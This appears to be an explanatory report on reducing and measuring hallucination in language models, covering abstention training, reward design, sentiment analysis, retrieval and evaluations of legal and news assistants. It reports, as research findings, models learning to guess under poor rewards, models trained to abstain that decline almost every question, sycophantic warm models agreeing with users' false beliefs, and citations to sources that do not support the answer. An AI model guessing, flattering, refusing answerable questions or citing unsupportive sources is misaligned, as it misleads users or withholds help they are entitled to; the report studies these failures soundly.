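In preference training, a model learns from which answer to a question a person or a judge model prefers. Developers use the general form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to make models polite and helpful. RLHF can reduce some false statements, such as common misconceptions, but in this test it slightly increased the share of wrong answers and reduced the number of correct answers by more than 11 per 100 questions.

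Training a model on preferences can reward a style that makes false answers convincing, so the choice of preferences matters. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) warns that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that judge models may prefer long answers even when they contain errors. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds that people prefer responses that agree with them, which was the problem behind the GPT-4o update described earlier.

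Reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback (RLKF) replaces general preferences with a ranking that puts correct answers above abstentions and abstentions above errors. It estimates which questions a model can answer correctly by sampling many answers and checking how consistent they are. This reduced wrong answers from 53.1% to 34.7%, but the model also gave about seven fewer correct answers per 100 questions.

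#### Training to abstain

R-Tuning first identifies the questions a model can't answer. In Wei and colleagues' version, the model tries each training question 256 times. If every attempt fails, the developer replaces the correct answer with "I don't know" and then fine-tunes the model on the altered set. Wrong answers fell by about 20 and correct answers by 12 per 100 questions.

The labels fit only the model that produced them, and they go out of date as training changes which questions that model can answer. The model may also start declining questions it handles well. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B got 83% right before R-Tuning. Afterward, it declined 91% of the problems and got 2.4% right. Its share of wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 6.4%, which would look like progress if reported alone.

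### Separate rewards for right, wrong and abstaining

In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own answers, and training makes those that receive a high reward more likely. Wei and colleagues use a method that samples several answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If "I don't know" and a wrong answer both receive −1, a group containing only these gives the model no reason to prefer either. Since a guess is sometimes right, the model learns to guess. In the test, this kind of training achieved the highest accuracy, but the model never declined to answer and 63% of its answers were wrong.

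TruthRL gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. In a group of abstentions and wrong answers, abstaining scores above average and becomes more likely. In a group that also contains enough correct answers, it scores below average and becomes less likely. Per 100 questions, a model trained with TruthRL gave about 33 fewer wrong answers and one fewer correct answer than the untrained model. Compared with right-or-wrong training, it gave about 43 fewer wrong answers and six fewer correct ones. The second comparison is a better measure of the correct answers lost by choosing TruthRL, because a developer able to use TruthRL could have used right-or-wrong training instead.

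Wei and colleagues also changed the reward for abstaining in an experiment where Llama answered CRAG questions from retrieved documents. By the same algebra as before, if the reward for abstaining is *a*, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + *a*)/2.

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
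| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the threshold from 25% to 50% removed 7.5 wrong answers per 100 questions and lost about one correct answer. Raising it to 75% removed another 3.6 wrong answers but lost six more correct ones. Wei and colleagues call the 50% threshold the best balance, and it does score highest of the three if a correct answer adds one point and a wrong answer subtracts one. If a wrong answer subtracts three points, the 75% threshold scores highest. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that the reward for abstaining controls this trade-off, and that moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

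#### The abstention trap

Other researchers have had less success with the same three rewards. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *KARL* that models could quickly learn to decline every question. Early in training, many groups of sampled answers contain errors and abstentions but no correct answers. Abstaining earns the highest reward in those groups, so the model may stop trying to answer before it has learned how.

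KARL, their alternative, varies the reward for abstaining by question. Abstaining earns +1 if no answer in the group is correct, and otherwise −1, the same as an error. For part of the data in the first stage of training, only correct answers earn a reward, so that the model learns to answer before it learns to be cautious. Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on NaturalQuestions, a set of real search queries, and tested it on other questions from the same set. The last two columns show their results scored with the penalty formula, in points per 100 questions.

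| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | −16.6 | −127.2 |
| Right or wrong | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 12.6 | −74.8 |
| Three fixed rewards | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 23.4 | 0.4 |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.0 | −7.4 |

Gao and colleagues say KARL reduces hallucination while maintaining accuracy, which is true compared with the untrained model. But KARL produced 13.6 fewer correct answers per 100 questions than right-or-wrong training, and fixed rewards produced 21.4 fewer. KARL scores higher than fixed rewards when the penalty for an error is 1 but lower when it is 3, so the better choice depends on how bad an error is.

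KARL's rule partly explains this. It treats a question as solvable if at least one answer in a group is correct, so even when seven of eight answers are wrong, the model learns that it should have answered. This may be acceptable in a quiz, but not for questions about visas.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) uses a more gradual reward for models that search for information. The reward for declining to answer falls as the estimated chance of success rises, and the model receives a further penalty if it begins to decline too often.

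#### When training silences a model

*Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model can almost stop answering questions even when the scoring rule is right. If most training questions are hard, answering loses points on average, and training lowers the model's general tendency to answer. This affects easy questions as well, so the model begins to decline them too. Once it hardly ever answers, it earns few points for being right, and the learning signal disappears. Developers usually add a term that pulls the model back toward its original behavior, but that pull weakens at the same time.

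Che and colleagues tested this on a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 500 questions it could answer. When made to answer, it was right 94% to 97% of the time. Yet within ten training steps, its median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1%. Meanwhile, the average reward rose toward zero, so the usual training chart would have shown an improvement. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering. A larger version with 7 billion parameters also collapsed and took more than 6,000 steps to recover.

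They found a second fault in a common training method that rescales rewards within each group. When nearly every sample is an abstention, rescaling removes the effect of the penalty's size. A penalty of 4.5 for a wrong answer should teach the model to answer only when its confidence is above 82%, but it learns to answer whenever its confidence is above 50%. This fault doesn't affect TruthRL, because its penalty of 1 already implies a 50% threshold.

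The collapse also requires that answering every question loses points overall. Before training, Wei and colleagues' model was right slightly more often than wrong on CRAG when it had documents, while Gao and colleagues' model was wrong much more often than right on NaturalQuestions. This is consistent with their different results, although the two experiments differ in other ways.

Che and colleagues recommend that the model answer every question during training and also report its confidence. It gets one reward for being right and another, 1 − (*y* − *c*)², for reporting its confidence accurately, where *c* is the confidence and *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second reward isn't enough alone, because a model that is always wrong and reports 0% confidence gets a perfect 1, while one that is right 40% of the time and reports 40% averages only 0.76. The reward for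 being right has to be large enough to outweigh this incentive to give wrong answers.

With this method, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 98% of the questions it should have answered. The experiments used short questions, one family of models and a single run at the larger size. Che and colleagues also read the confidence from the model's internal state, so it is unclear whether confidence expressed in words would work as well. The method is still attractive for a company that deploys models, because it could choose its own threshold after training. The invented airline could set one threshold for baggage questions and a stricter one for visa questions without further training.

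### Robust training

Robust training aims to keep a model's answers correct when inputs are unusual, noisy or misleading. The developer takes a question with a known answer and makes altered copies, for example with misspellings, an irrelevant document or a false premise. The developer then trains the model to give the correct answer despite these changes. At the airline, the copies might include "wats the wieght limit for hand lugage" and a question accompanied by the page on transporting pets.

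Wei and colleagues didn't train on deliberately altered questions, but they tested Llama with documents on comparison questions such as "Which is larger, A or B?", which tend to provoke guesses because the question contains the possible answers. The untrained model got 39.8% wrong and the R-Tuning version 43.7%. TruthRL reduced wrong answers to 16.5% and raised correct answers from about 50% to 69%. So the benefit of the three rewards, unlike that of the "I don't know" labels, extended to at least one kind of misleading question.

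Their results also show that giving a model documents can increase its wrong answers. Averaged over the four benchmarks, adding documents raised the untrained Llama model's correct answers from 32.1% to 37.7%, but also raised its wrong answers from 53.1% to 54.1%, because it declined to answer less often. After TruthRL training, adding documents raised correct answers from 31.0% to 44.4% and slightly reduced wrong answers. An airline that relies on documents would therefore benefit from a model that has learned to recognize when they don't contain the answer.

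A robustness score has to count correct answers, not matching ones, because an assistant that gives the outdated limit of 10 kilograms for every spelling of the baggage question is consistent but wrong. Training a model to resist misleading documents could also make it reject true ones. When the airline cuts its limit to 8 kilograms, the new page contradicts what the model may have learned from older websites, and the model has to accept the page. A test set should include both false documents to reject and surprising but true ones to follow.

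### Facts that change after training

No training method gives a model facts that didn't exist when it was trained. Training a model to abstain is of limited help here because it teaches the model to recognize questions it couldn't answer during training. If a model learned the 10-kilogram limit from many sources, its confidence would have been justified then, and nothing inside it would indicate that the rule has changed. Retraining for every new fare season would be slow and would bring back the risks of fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts, so the airline needs current documents for rules that change.

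### What to ask a supplier

Most organizations that deploy a model can't retrain it, but they can ask its supplier for better evidence. The invented airline should ask what share of questions the model answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined, because none of these figures is enough on its own. It should also ask how many questions the new version declines that the previous version answered correctly.

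The supplier could report scores at several stated penalties for errors, such as 0, 1, 3 and 9, which would show whether the model becomes more cautious as the penalty rises. If the supplier won't do this, the airline can run the test itself with the code that Kalai and colleagues have published. Their experiment with four models cost about $2,800.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* that benchmark reports should routinely include measures of calibration. The airline could ask for these measures on questions like its own, and for the final version of the model, since training after pretraining can disrupt calibration. It should consider accuracy as well, because a model that is always wrong and reports 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated, as Kalai and colleagues point out.

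If a supplier offers to fine-tune a model on the airline's rules, the airline should ask for test results from before and after the training on two sets of questions, one that the training covers and one that it doesn't. The second set would show whether the model has become more likely to invent answers. The supplier should also state the date when the model's training data ends and give notice before replacing the model, because a new version may decline different questions and make different errors.

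## Sentiment analysis and what it can detect

Sentiment analysis automatically classifies the attitude or emotion a text expresses. Companies ran it on product reviews and social media posts long before they had chatbots, so many already own the software. It has little in common with checking facts, so it is a poor substitute for that in an assessment.

### How software scores a sentence

The oldest method uses a list of words, each with a score. VADER, a free tool that many researchers use, scores words from −4 (most negative) to +4 (most positive). According to vaderSentiment's *About the Scoring*, the tool adds up the scores of the words in a text, adjusts them by a few rules and scales the result to between −1 and +1. One rule makes a positive word negative when it follows "not".

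An example in vaderSentiment's *Python Code Example* is "VADER is smart, handsome, and funny." The list gives "smart" 1.7, "handsome" 2.2 and "funny" 1.9, and has no scores for the other words, so the total is 5.8. The tool then scales it:

5.8 ÷ √(5.8² + 15) = 0.83

The opposite sentence, "VADER is not smart, handsome, nor funny", scores about −0.74. Replacing "VADER" with a person's name would leave both scores the same, whichever description was true.

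To train a sentiment classifier, people label a few thousand texts as positive or negative, and a program learns which patterns of words go with each label. It can learn that "unpredictable" is praise for a thriller and a complaint about a flight schedule, if the examples include both. More recently, companies have instructed a general language model to rate a text, which requires no labeled examples.

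Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2025) write in *An Overview of Model Uncertainty and Variability in LLM-based Sentiment Analysis* that language models handle context better than older methods, which often missed sarcasm. But unlike a word list, a language model may give the same text different scores on different runs. When they had GPT-4o rate one restaurant review 100 times on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), the scores ranged from 0.3 to 0.6. If an airline counted every message scoring below 0.5 as a complaint, a message whose scores varied this much could be a complaint on one run and not on the next.

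They also had another model, Mixtral 8x22B, rate reviews of a London restaurant twice, once with a number and once with a label. Some reviews it labeled negative had fairly high scores, and some it labeled positive had low ones. These small demonstrations used older models, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is now. Averaging several runs would steady the scores, but it wouldn't help with a joke that the model misreads every time. A company that tracks sentiment from week to week should also keep the model and instructions fixed, or it may mistake a change in its classifier for a change in customer sentiment.

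### Three uses in an assessment

Sentiment analysis can check the tone of an assistant's outputs. An airline, for example, could score its assistant's answers to find rude or inappropriately cheerful ones, such as a reply that begins "Great news!" to a passenger who has just missed a funeral. To detect inappropriate cheerfulness, the software must also score the passenger's message, because the reply looks fine by itself.

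Sentiment analysis can also help sort complaints when there are too many to read. Almulla, Assi and Hassan (2025), in *Understanding the Challenges and Promises of Developing Generative AI Apps*, used language models to extract users' opinions from 676,066 reviews of 173 apps. Chhetri, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025) did similar work on 894,000 reviews that discussed AI features, starting with a set labeled by people so they could check the software against it. Both projects sorted reviews by topic as well as sentiment, which is more useful than sentiment alone to the people fixing the product.

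Finally, sudden changes in how users react are one of several signals a company can monitor after release. If the share of angry messages to the airline's assistant rose from 10% to 15% in an afternoon, the airline should find out why.

### Hallucination reports in app reviews

Massenon, Gambo and colleagues, in *My AI is Lying to Me*, searched for reports of hallucination in about 3 million reviews of 90 AI apps, written from 2022 to 2024. They narrowed the reviews down in stages:

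1. A search for words such as "chatbot" and "answer" left about 350,000 reviews that seemed to concern AI features.
2. A search for phrases such as "made up" and "makes no sense" left about 20,000.
3. Software ranked these by how likely they were to report a hallucination, and two researchers read the top 1,000.
4. The researchers confirmed 350 reports.

Of the 350, 38% described factual errors, 25% nonsense or irrelevant output, and 15% invented details. This definition of hallucination is broad because it includes obvious nonsense, which doesn't mislead anyone.

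Massenon and colleagues put the prevalence of hallucination reports in app reviews at 1.75%, which is 350 divided by 20,000. That calculation assumes that the 19,000 reviews nobody read contained no reports. Among the 1,000 they read, the rate was 35%. The rate in the rest is unknown, though probably lower because the software had ranked them lower. They also state that 65% of the reviews the software picked were genuine reports, which is inconsistent with 350 out of 1,000. None of these figures measures how often the apps hallucinate, since many errors never appear in a review.

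Hallucinations are probably linked to negative sentiment, but the study's selection of reviews makes the link look stronger than it is, by an unknown amount. Passages that described a hallucination had an average VADER score of −0.65, against +0.15 for other reviews of AI features, and the reviews gave 1.8 stars on average, against 3.5. The ranking software favored reviews with negative sentiment and low ratings, so the researchers were more likely to read an angry report than a calm one. A four-star review that mentioned a wrong date in passing was less likely to be among the 1,000 selected.

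The types of complaint are more useful than the rates. The airline could search passengers' messages for claims that the assistant was wrong or made something up, which is much more specific than searching for anger.

### Why anger is a poor guide to false answers

Suppose the airline's assistant replies, "Happy to help! Your cabin bag can weigh up to 10 kilograms." The limit is 8, so the answer is false. Changing the 10 to an 8 makes it true but leaves its VADER score the same, because VADER's word list has no scores for numbers. A better sentiment classifier would not detect the error either, since both versions express the same attitude.

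Users' feedback is unlikely to show whether an answer was correct, because most people ask a question when they don't know the answer. Resaro makes this point about Singapore Airlines' assistant. False answers can also be more welcome than true ones. A passenger who reads a false promise of a refund has no reason to complain yet, while one who correctly learns that the fare is non-refundable may be furious.

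For example, suppose the invented airline's software raises an alert for every angry reaction. Assume that 5% of passengers who receive a false answer react angrily, and that 10% of those who receive a correct answer react angrily because the answer is unwelcome.

| Answer | Number a day | Share who react angrily | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 400 | 5% | 20 |
| Correct | 9,600 | 10% | 960 |
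| All | 10,000 | | 980 |

Only 20 of the 980 alerts concern false answers, so precision is about 2%. There are 400 false answers in total, so recall is 5%. Under these assumptions, staff who checked 980 answers at random would find about 39 false ones, nearly twice as many as they would find by following the alerts.

The daily total of alerts can be misleading in the same way. If a fault doubled the number of false answers to 800, the airline would get 40 alerts from those and 920 from the 9,200 correct answers. The total would fall from 980 to 960, which is too small a change to stand out from normal daily variation.

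The percentages are invented, and the result depends on them. If half of the misled passengers knew at once that the answer was false and said so angrily, the alerts would catch 200 of the 400 false answers, and their precision would be 17%. That might be realistic for a tool used by experts in its subject, but it is much less likely for airline passengers, who may not discover a mistake until they reach the airport.

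#### Asking users directly

Researchers can ask users about reliability in a questionnaire instead of inferring it from their mood. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* has five pairs of statements, each with one favorable and one unfavorable statement. The pairs cover factual accuracy, sources, logic, deceptive presentation and response to correction. Users rate each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The score for a pair is the favorable rating minus the unfavorable one, divided by 4. For example, if a user agrees that a response was factually reliable (+1) and strongly disagrees that the model often made things up (−2), the accuracy score is (1 − (−2)) ÷ 4 = 0.75. The overall score is the average of the five pair scores and ranges from −1 to +1.

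In a trial, 193 people each completed the questionnaire for two chatbots. Average scores were 0.34 for factual accuracy, 0.18 for sources and 0.09 for deceptive presentation, for which a higher score means less deceptive. A single sentiment score could not have separated these complaints.

The scale still measures *perceived* reliability, and its developers have not yet compared it with any objective measure. They acknowledge that a confidently wrong system will score well if users can't detect its errors. The trial also made errors easier to detect than usual, because participants asked about things they knew or could easily check and tried to trick the system with invented people and events. Passengers would probably miss more errors, as some field testers in NIST's pilot seem to have done.

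### Whether warmer models make more mistakes

A model's tone and accuracy may still be connected. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) tested whether training a model to sound friendlier makes it less accurate. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style, instructing it to keep the content the same. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations and tested them on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

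*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), the peer-reviewed version in *Nature*, reports that warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The gap between warm and original models was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In one example, a user who feels down says that the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathizes and agrees. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above the average effect on plain questions.

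Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever style it teaches, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models (two in the 2025 version) on "cold" rewrites of the same conversations. These models did about as well as the originals or better. Instructing a model to be warm, without any training, had an effect similar to that of warm training, but smaller and less consistent.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) object in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the comparison lacks a neutral version. They fine-tuned three small models on a larger set of similar conversations, once with the original replies and once with warm rewrites. The table shows the share of correct answers on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and TriviaQA, a trivia test.

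| Model | Test | Before training | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Misconceptions | 74% | 65% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Trivia | 66% | 64% | 60% |
| Qwen3 8B | Misconceptions | 82% | 73% | 76% |
| Qwen3 8B | Trivia | 54% | 49% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Misconceptions | 73% | 70% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Trivia | 49% | 35% | 44% |

Training on the original replies caused most of the damage, and often as much as training on the warm rewrites did. Shi and colleagues conclude that the root cause is the mismatch between the training conversations and the test questions, rather than warmth.

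Their own results don't fully support this. On trivia, the warm versions of Llama and Qwen lost four more points than the neutral ones. In a second experiment, they trained the models on data that matched the tests, which removed most of the general damage. Yet uniform warmth still lowered all three models' scores by 9 to 23 points on a test of honesty under pressure. When they matched the tone to the task, one model's score rose by 20 points and the other two fell by only 6 and 8.

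The two studies are also hard to compare. The cold training used much larger models, and small ones may be easier to damage. A cold style may itself improve accuracy, so it may not be a neutral comparison either. Nobody has yet trained large models on the original replies, which is the obvious test. For now, there is fairly good evidence that warmth can make a model more willing to agree with a user who is wrong, and weaker evidence that it makes a model less accurate in general.

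If a supplier offers the airline a friendlier version of its model, the airline should run the same test questions on both versions. Some should come from passengers who are upset and mistaken, such as "My mother is in hospital and I have to cancel. I get all my money back, don't I?"

### Whether the user's tone changes the answer

In *Prompt Sentiment*, Gandhi and Gandhi (2025) wrote versions of 500 prompts in positive, neutral and negative tones and gave them to five models. The average factual score was 92.3% for neutral prompts, 89.7% for positive ones and 84.5% for negative ones.

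This evidence is weak because much of the fact-checking was automatic, several of the models were already old, and the results have no margins of error. Changing the sentiment also changed some of the questions. The neutral prompt "Discuss economic policies in 2024" became "Why are 2024 policies failing?", which assumes the policies are failing. A worse answer to the second prompt could be due to that assumption rather than to emotion.

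Multiple-choice tests avoid this problem because the tester can add a polite or rude opening without changing the question. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) found that GPT-4o answered 84.8% of questions correctly after very rude openings and 80.8% after very polite ones. The test had only 50 questions, so that is a difference of two answers. When they repeated the test for a longer study, the gap shrank to 0.4 points.

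That study, Dobariya and Kumar (2026), also called *Mind Your Tone*, added 570 questions, three models and two tones. Threats lowered GPT-5-nano's accuracy from 82.4% to 71.2% but raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89.4% to 90.7%. Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, compared three other models and found significant effects only in some humanities subjects. These effects mostly disappeared when they pooled the subjects.

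Real passengers are more likely to be distressed than to threaten the software. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to 1,664 test questions. The untrained Llama model's score on medical reasoning fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred the user to crisis support instead of answering. But its score on school mathematics rose from 44% to 55%.

Tone can matter a good deal, but the size and direction of the effect vary from one model to another, so the airline can't rely on a general rule such as "angry customers get worse answers". It can instead add a few emotional versions of each important question to its test set and compare the error rates, which requires an answer key but no sentiment analysis.

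### What the method is good for

Sentiment analysis works best when the airline wants to know about the assistant's tone. It can show whether a new version has become curt, or whether it gushes at people who are complaining. Someone still has to decide which tone is right, and users' praise isn't enough to go by. OpenAI found this with a sycophantic GPT-4o update that its trial users seemed to like.

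Sentiment analysis can also help decide whom to answer first. An angry passenger may need to talk to a person quickly, whether or not the assistant was right, so the 960 alerts about correct answers can still be useful for customer care. A correct answer that angers many people may also point to a badly worded page or an unpopular rule.

A sudden rise in anger is a reason to read the messages, but it does not measure errors. If the airline's staff read 50 of the angry messages and learned that a dozen passengers had paid a baggage fee after the assistant told them the limit was 10 kilograms, they would find the outdated page. The evidence would be in the passengers' accounts of the fee, some of which might be polite.

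## Shaping answers with documents, instructions and fixed formats

Once the invented airline's staff find the outdated baggage page, they can correct it, and the assistant will start giving the right limit without further training. The documents and instructions a model receives shape its answer before it starts writing, and a required format shapes the answer as it writes. These controls and the later checks on finished answers are forms of output shaping, which leaves the model's weights (the numbers set by training) unchanged.

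### How retrieval works

Retrieval-augmented generation starts before any passenger asks a question:

1. Software splits the airline's documents into short passages.
2. A program called an embedding model turns each passage into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. When a passenger asks a question, the same program turns the question into a list.
4. The search picks the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. Many systems also search for exact words, which helps with things like fare codes.
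5. Software combines those passages, the question and the airline's instructions into one text, and the model writes an answer from it.

Suppose each list has only two numbers, and "Does a pushchair travel free?" becomes (0.9, 0.3). A passage about suitcases is (0.8, 0.4) and one about refunds is (0.2, 0.9). One way to compare lists is to multiply the matching numbers and add the results. The suitcase passage scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.84 and the refund passage scores 0.45, so the search picks the suitcase passage, although it doesn't mention pushchairs. The search always finds a closest passage, even when the documents don't contain the answer. The airline could set a minimum score, but a passage can score highly without answering the question.

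Splitting the documents can also separate a rule from its exceptions. If one passage ends with the rule on free cancellation within 24 hours and the next begins with the one-week condition, the search may fetch only the rule, and the model's answer will then leave out the condition. Splitting documents at their headings keeps more rules together with their exceptions.

Searching by meaning works for policies written in prose, but Shoeibi and colleagues point out that it generally doesn't work for databases, where the model needs a description of the tables and some sample queries to write its own query. If the airline kept its weight limits in a database, the assistant could look up a single current figure instead of choosing among web pages of different ages.

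### Where the airline's 4% comes from

A false answer can arise because the search doesn't find the right passage, or because the model receives the right passage and doesn't follow it. Suppose the airline's search finds a passage with the correct, current rule for 97% of questions, and the model follows that passage 99% of the time. Then about 96% of answers are right (0.97 × 0.99). Of 10,000 answers a day, about 400 are false, 300 because the search missed the right passage and 97 because the model didn't follow it (1% of the other 9,700).

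This calculation assumes that every failed search leads to a false answer, although a real assistant would sometimes guess correctly or decline to answer. The 300 include answers based on the outdated baggage page, because the search did not supply a current rule.

| Change | Search succeeds | Model follows the passage | False answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 99% | 4.0% |
| Perfect model | 97% | 100% | 3.0% |
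| Half as many search failures | 98.5% | 99% | 2.5% |
| Perfect search | 100% | 99% | 1.0% |
| Both improved | 99.5% | 99.5% | 1.0% |

If the airline paid for a better model and changed nothing else, it would still have 300 false answers a day, three times the number its 1% pass mark allows. Scoring retrieval and grounding separately, as testers did for Singapore Airlines, shows which of the two needs work.

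To reduce the 300, the airline needs better documents and a better search. It can add the words passengers use, such as "buggy" and "stroller", to the pushchair page. Software can rephrase vague questions before the search, and a second program can reorder the results. Shoeibi and colleagues also suggest giving documents a validity period. If the baggage page had expired when the limit changed, the search would have stopped using it. But the search would also drop correct pages if their owners forgot to renew them, so some questions would go unanswered.

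To reduce the 97, the airline can write clearer instructions, remove distracting passages or change the model.

### Legal research tools in 2024

Companies that sell legal research tools once claimed that retrieval almost eliminated hallucination. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In the spring of 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested one of its tools and two from Thomson Reuters with 202 legal questions. They registered the questions in advance so that they couldn't select them after seeing the results, and they scored the answers by hand. Another scorer independently assessed 48 of the answers and agreed with the original verdict on 85% of them.

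They called an answer accurate if it was correct and properly cited, and incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no source for its main claims. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
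| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

GPT-4, answering without documents, hallucinated more often than Lexis+ AI, Westlaw or Ask Practical Law AI. But much of the advantage of the last two, both from Thomson Reuters, came from giving fewer complete answers. Among complete answers, 21% of Lexis+ AI's were hallucinated, compared with 44% of Westlaw's and 46% of Ask Practical Law AI's. Magesh and colleagues found that when the two Thomson Reuters tools did answer, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

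The tools also failed for different reasons. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers but only 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's and 61% of Westlaw's. In one retrieval failure, Lexis+ AI was asked for notable opinions written by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, and offered a real case by another judge, probably because the plaintiff's name was Luther. In one reasoning failure, Westlaw had the right case but reported a promise by the defendant as the court's decision.

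These figures are out of date, because LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the test and models have improved a great deal. The questions were also deliberately difficult, so the rates don't reflect ordinary legal work. The distinction between the two kinds of failure is still useful, because a law firm could have complained to both companies about "hallucinations" when their tools needed different fixes.

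### News assistants in 2025 and 2026

News questions are a demanding test of retrieval because the events are often too recent for the model to have learned about them in training. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026 with 2,100 multiple-choice questions about the same day's BBC reporting in six languages. Four got more than 90% right, led by Gemini 3 Flash with 95.6%. GPT-5 got 85% and the older GPT-4o-mini 69%. With web search turned off, accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%.

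Multiple choice makes the task easier. When the researchers asked one day's questions both ways, accuracy was 87% with answer options and about 70% without them. The lower figure is more relevant to the airline because its passengers ask open-ended questions.

About 71% of the errors came from retrieval. In 39% of errors the chatbot found nothing relevant enough, and in 33% it found a source on the same topic with different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article put India's share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%, but a chatbot answered from English-language sources that put it at 10% to 12%. Only 3% of errors came from misreading the correct source, and another 8% from overriding the evidence with the model's own beliefs or reasoning. These shares are uncertain because three language models assigned the categories, and all three agreed on just over half of the errors. Still, the pattern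 is close to the invented airline example, in which search causes about three quarters of the false answers.

Good retrieval did not protect the chatbots from misleading questions. When the researchers slightly altered a fact in the question, the models' scores fell from 88%–96% to 19%–70%. The most vulnerable model accepted the false premise 64% of the time. The airline should therefore test with questions such as "Since you no longer charge for changes, how do I move my flight?"

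In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested how AI assistants use news sources. They put a common set of 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and their journalists rated 2,709 responses. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the report on the project by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, found at least one significant problem in 45% of the responses.

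The 45% figure includes problems other than false answers. Significant problems with accuracy affected 20% of responses, and problems with sources affected 31%. Gemini also raised the average considerably, with significant problems in 76% of its responses, compared with an average of about 34% for the other three. Some inaccuracies were still very basic. More than a month after Pope Francis died, Copilot named him as the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same response.

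The journalists were judging products that compete with their employers for readers, which may have made them stricter, though they also know the subject well. In the BBC's ratings alone, the share of responses with significant problems fell from 51% in the first round to 37% about six months later, but the questions and product versions had also changed. According to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), the union was still citing the 45% figure in July 2026, when it was a year out of date.

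More recent test results are more encouraging. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. The airline could similarly compare its assistant with the search box on its website, which passengers would otherwise use.

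### Citations that exist and citations that support

Many organizations require their assistant to cite a source for each claim. These answers from the invented assistant show several ways a citation can fail. The correct limit is 8 kilograms.

| Answer | Link | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| 8 kilograms | Current baggage page | None |
| 8 kilograms | Page about pets | The link does not support the claim |
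| 8 kilograms | None | The passenger cannot check the claim |
| 10 kilograms | Outdated baggage page | The link supports a false claim |

Magesh and colleagues count the link to the pets page as a hallucination even though the answer is true, because the assistant falsely presents the page as evidence. They treat the answer with no link as merely incomplete. LexisNexis could defend its advertisement only under a much narrower definition, in which a citation is free of hallucination if it links to a real document.

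The number of citations is a poor measure of quality. In the test by Suzgun and colleagues, GPT-5 cited a source in 98% of its responses and ranked fifth of six models in accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro cited one in 85% and ranked third. Six models are too few to rule out a link between citing and accuracy, but the airline can't use citation rates to judge accuracy. Finland's public broadcaster Yle, which took part in the European project, called references that don't support the text "ceremonial citations". In one response to a Belgian broadcaster about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine sources but used only three, and the other six included an article about a mumps outbreak in 2012.

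Readers rarely catch such problems. In *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, Reeves (2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Citations may therefore be most useful to the airline's staff, who can use them to trace a wrong answer to the page that caused it.

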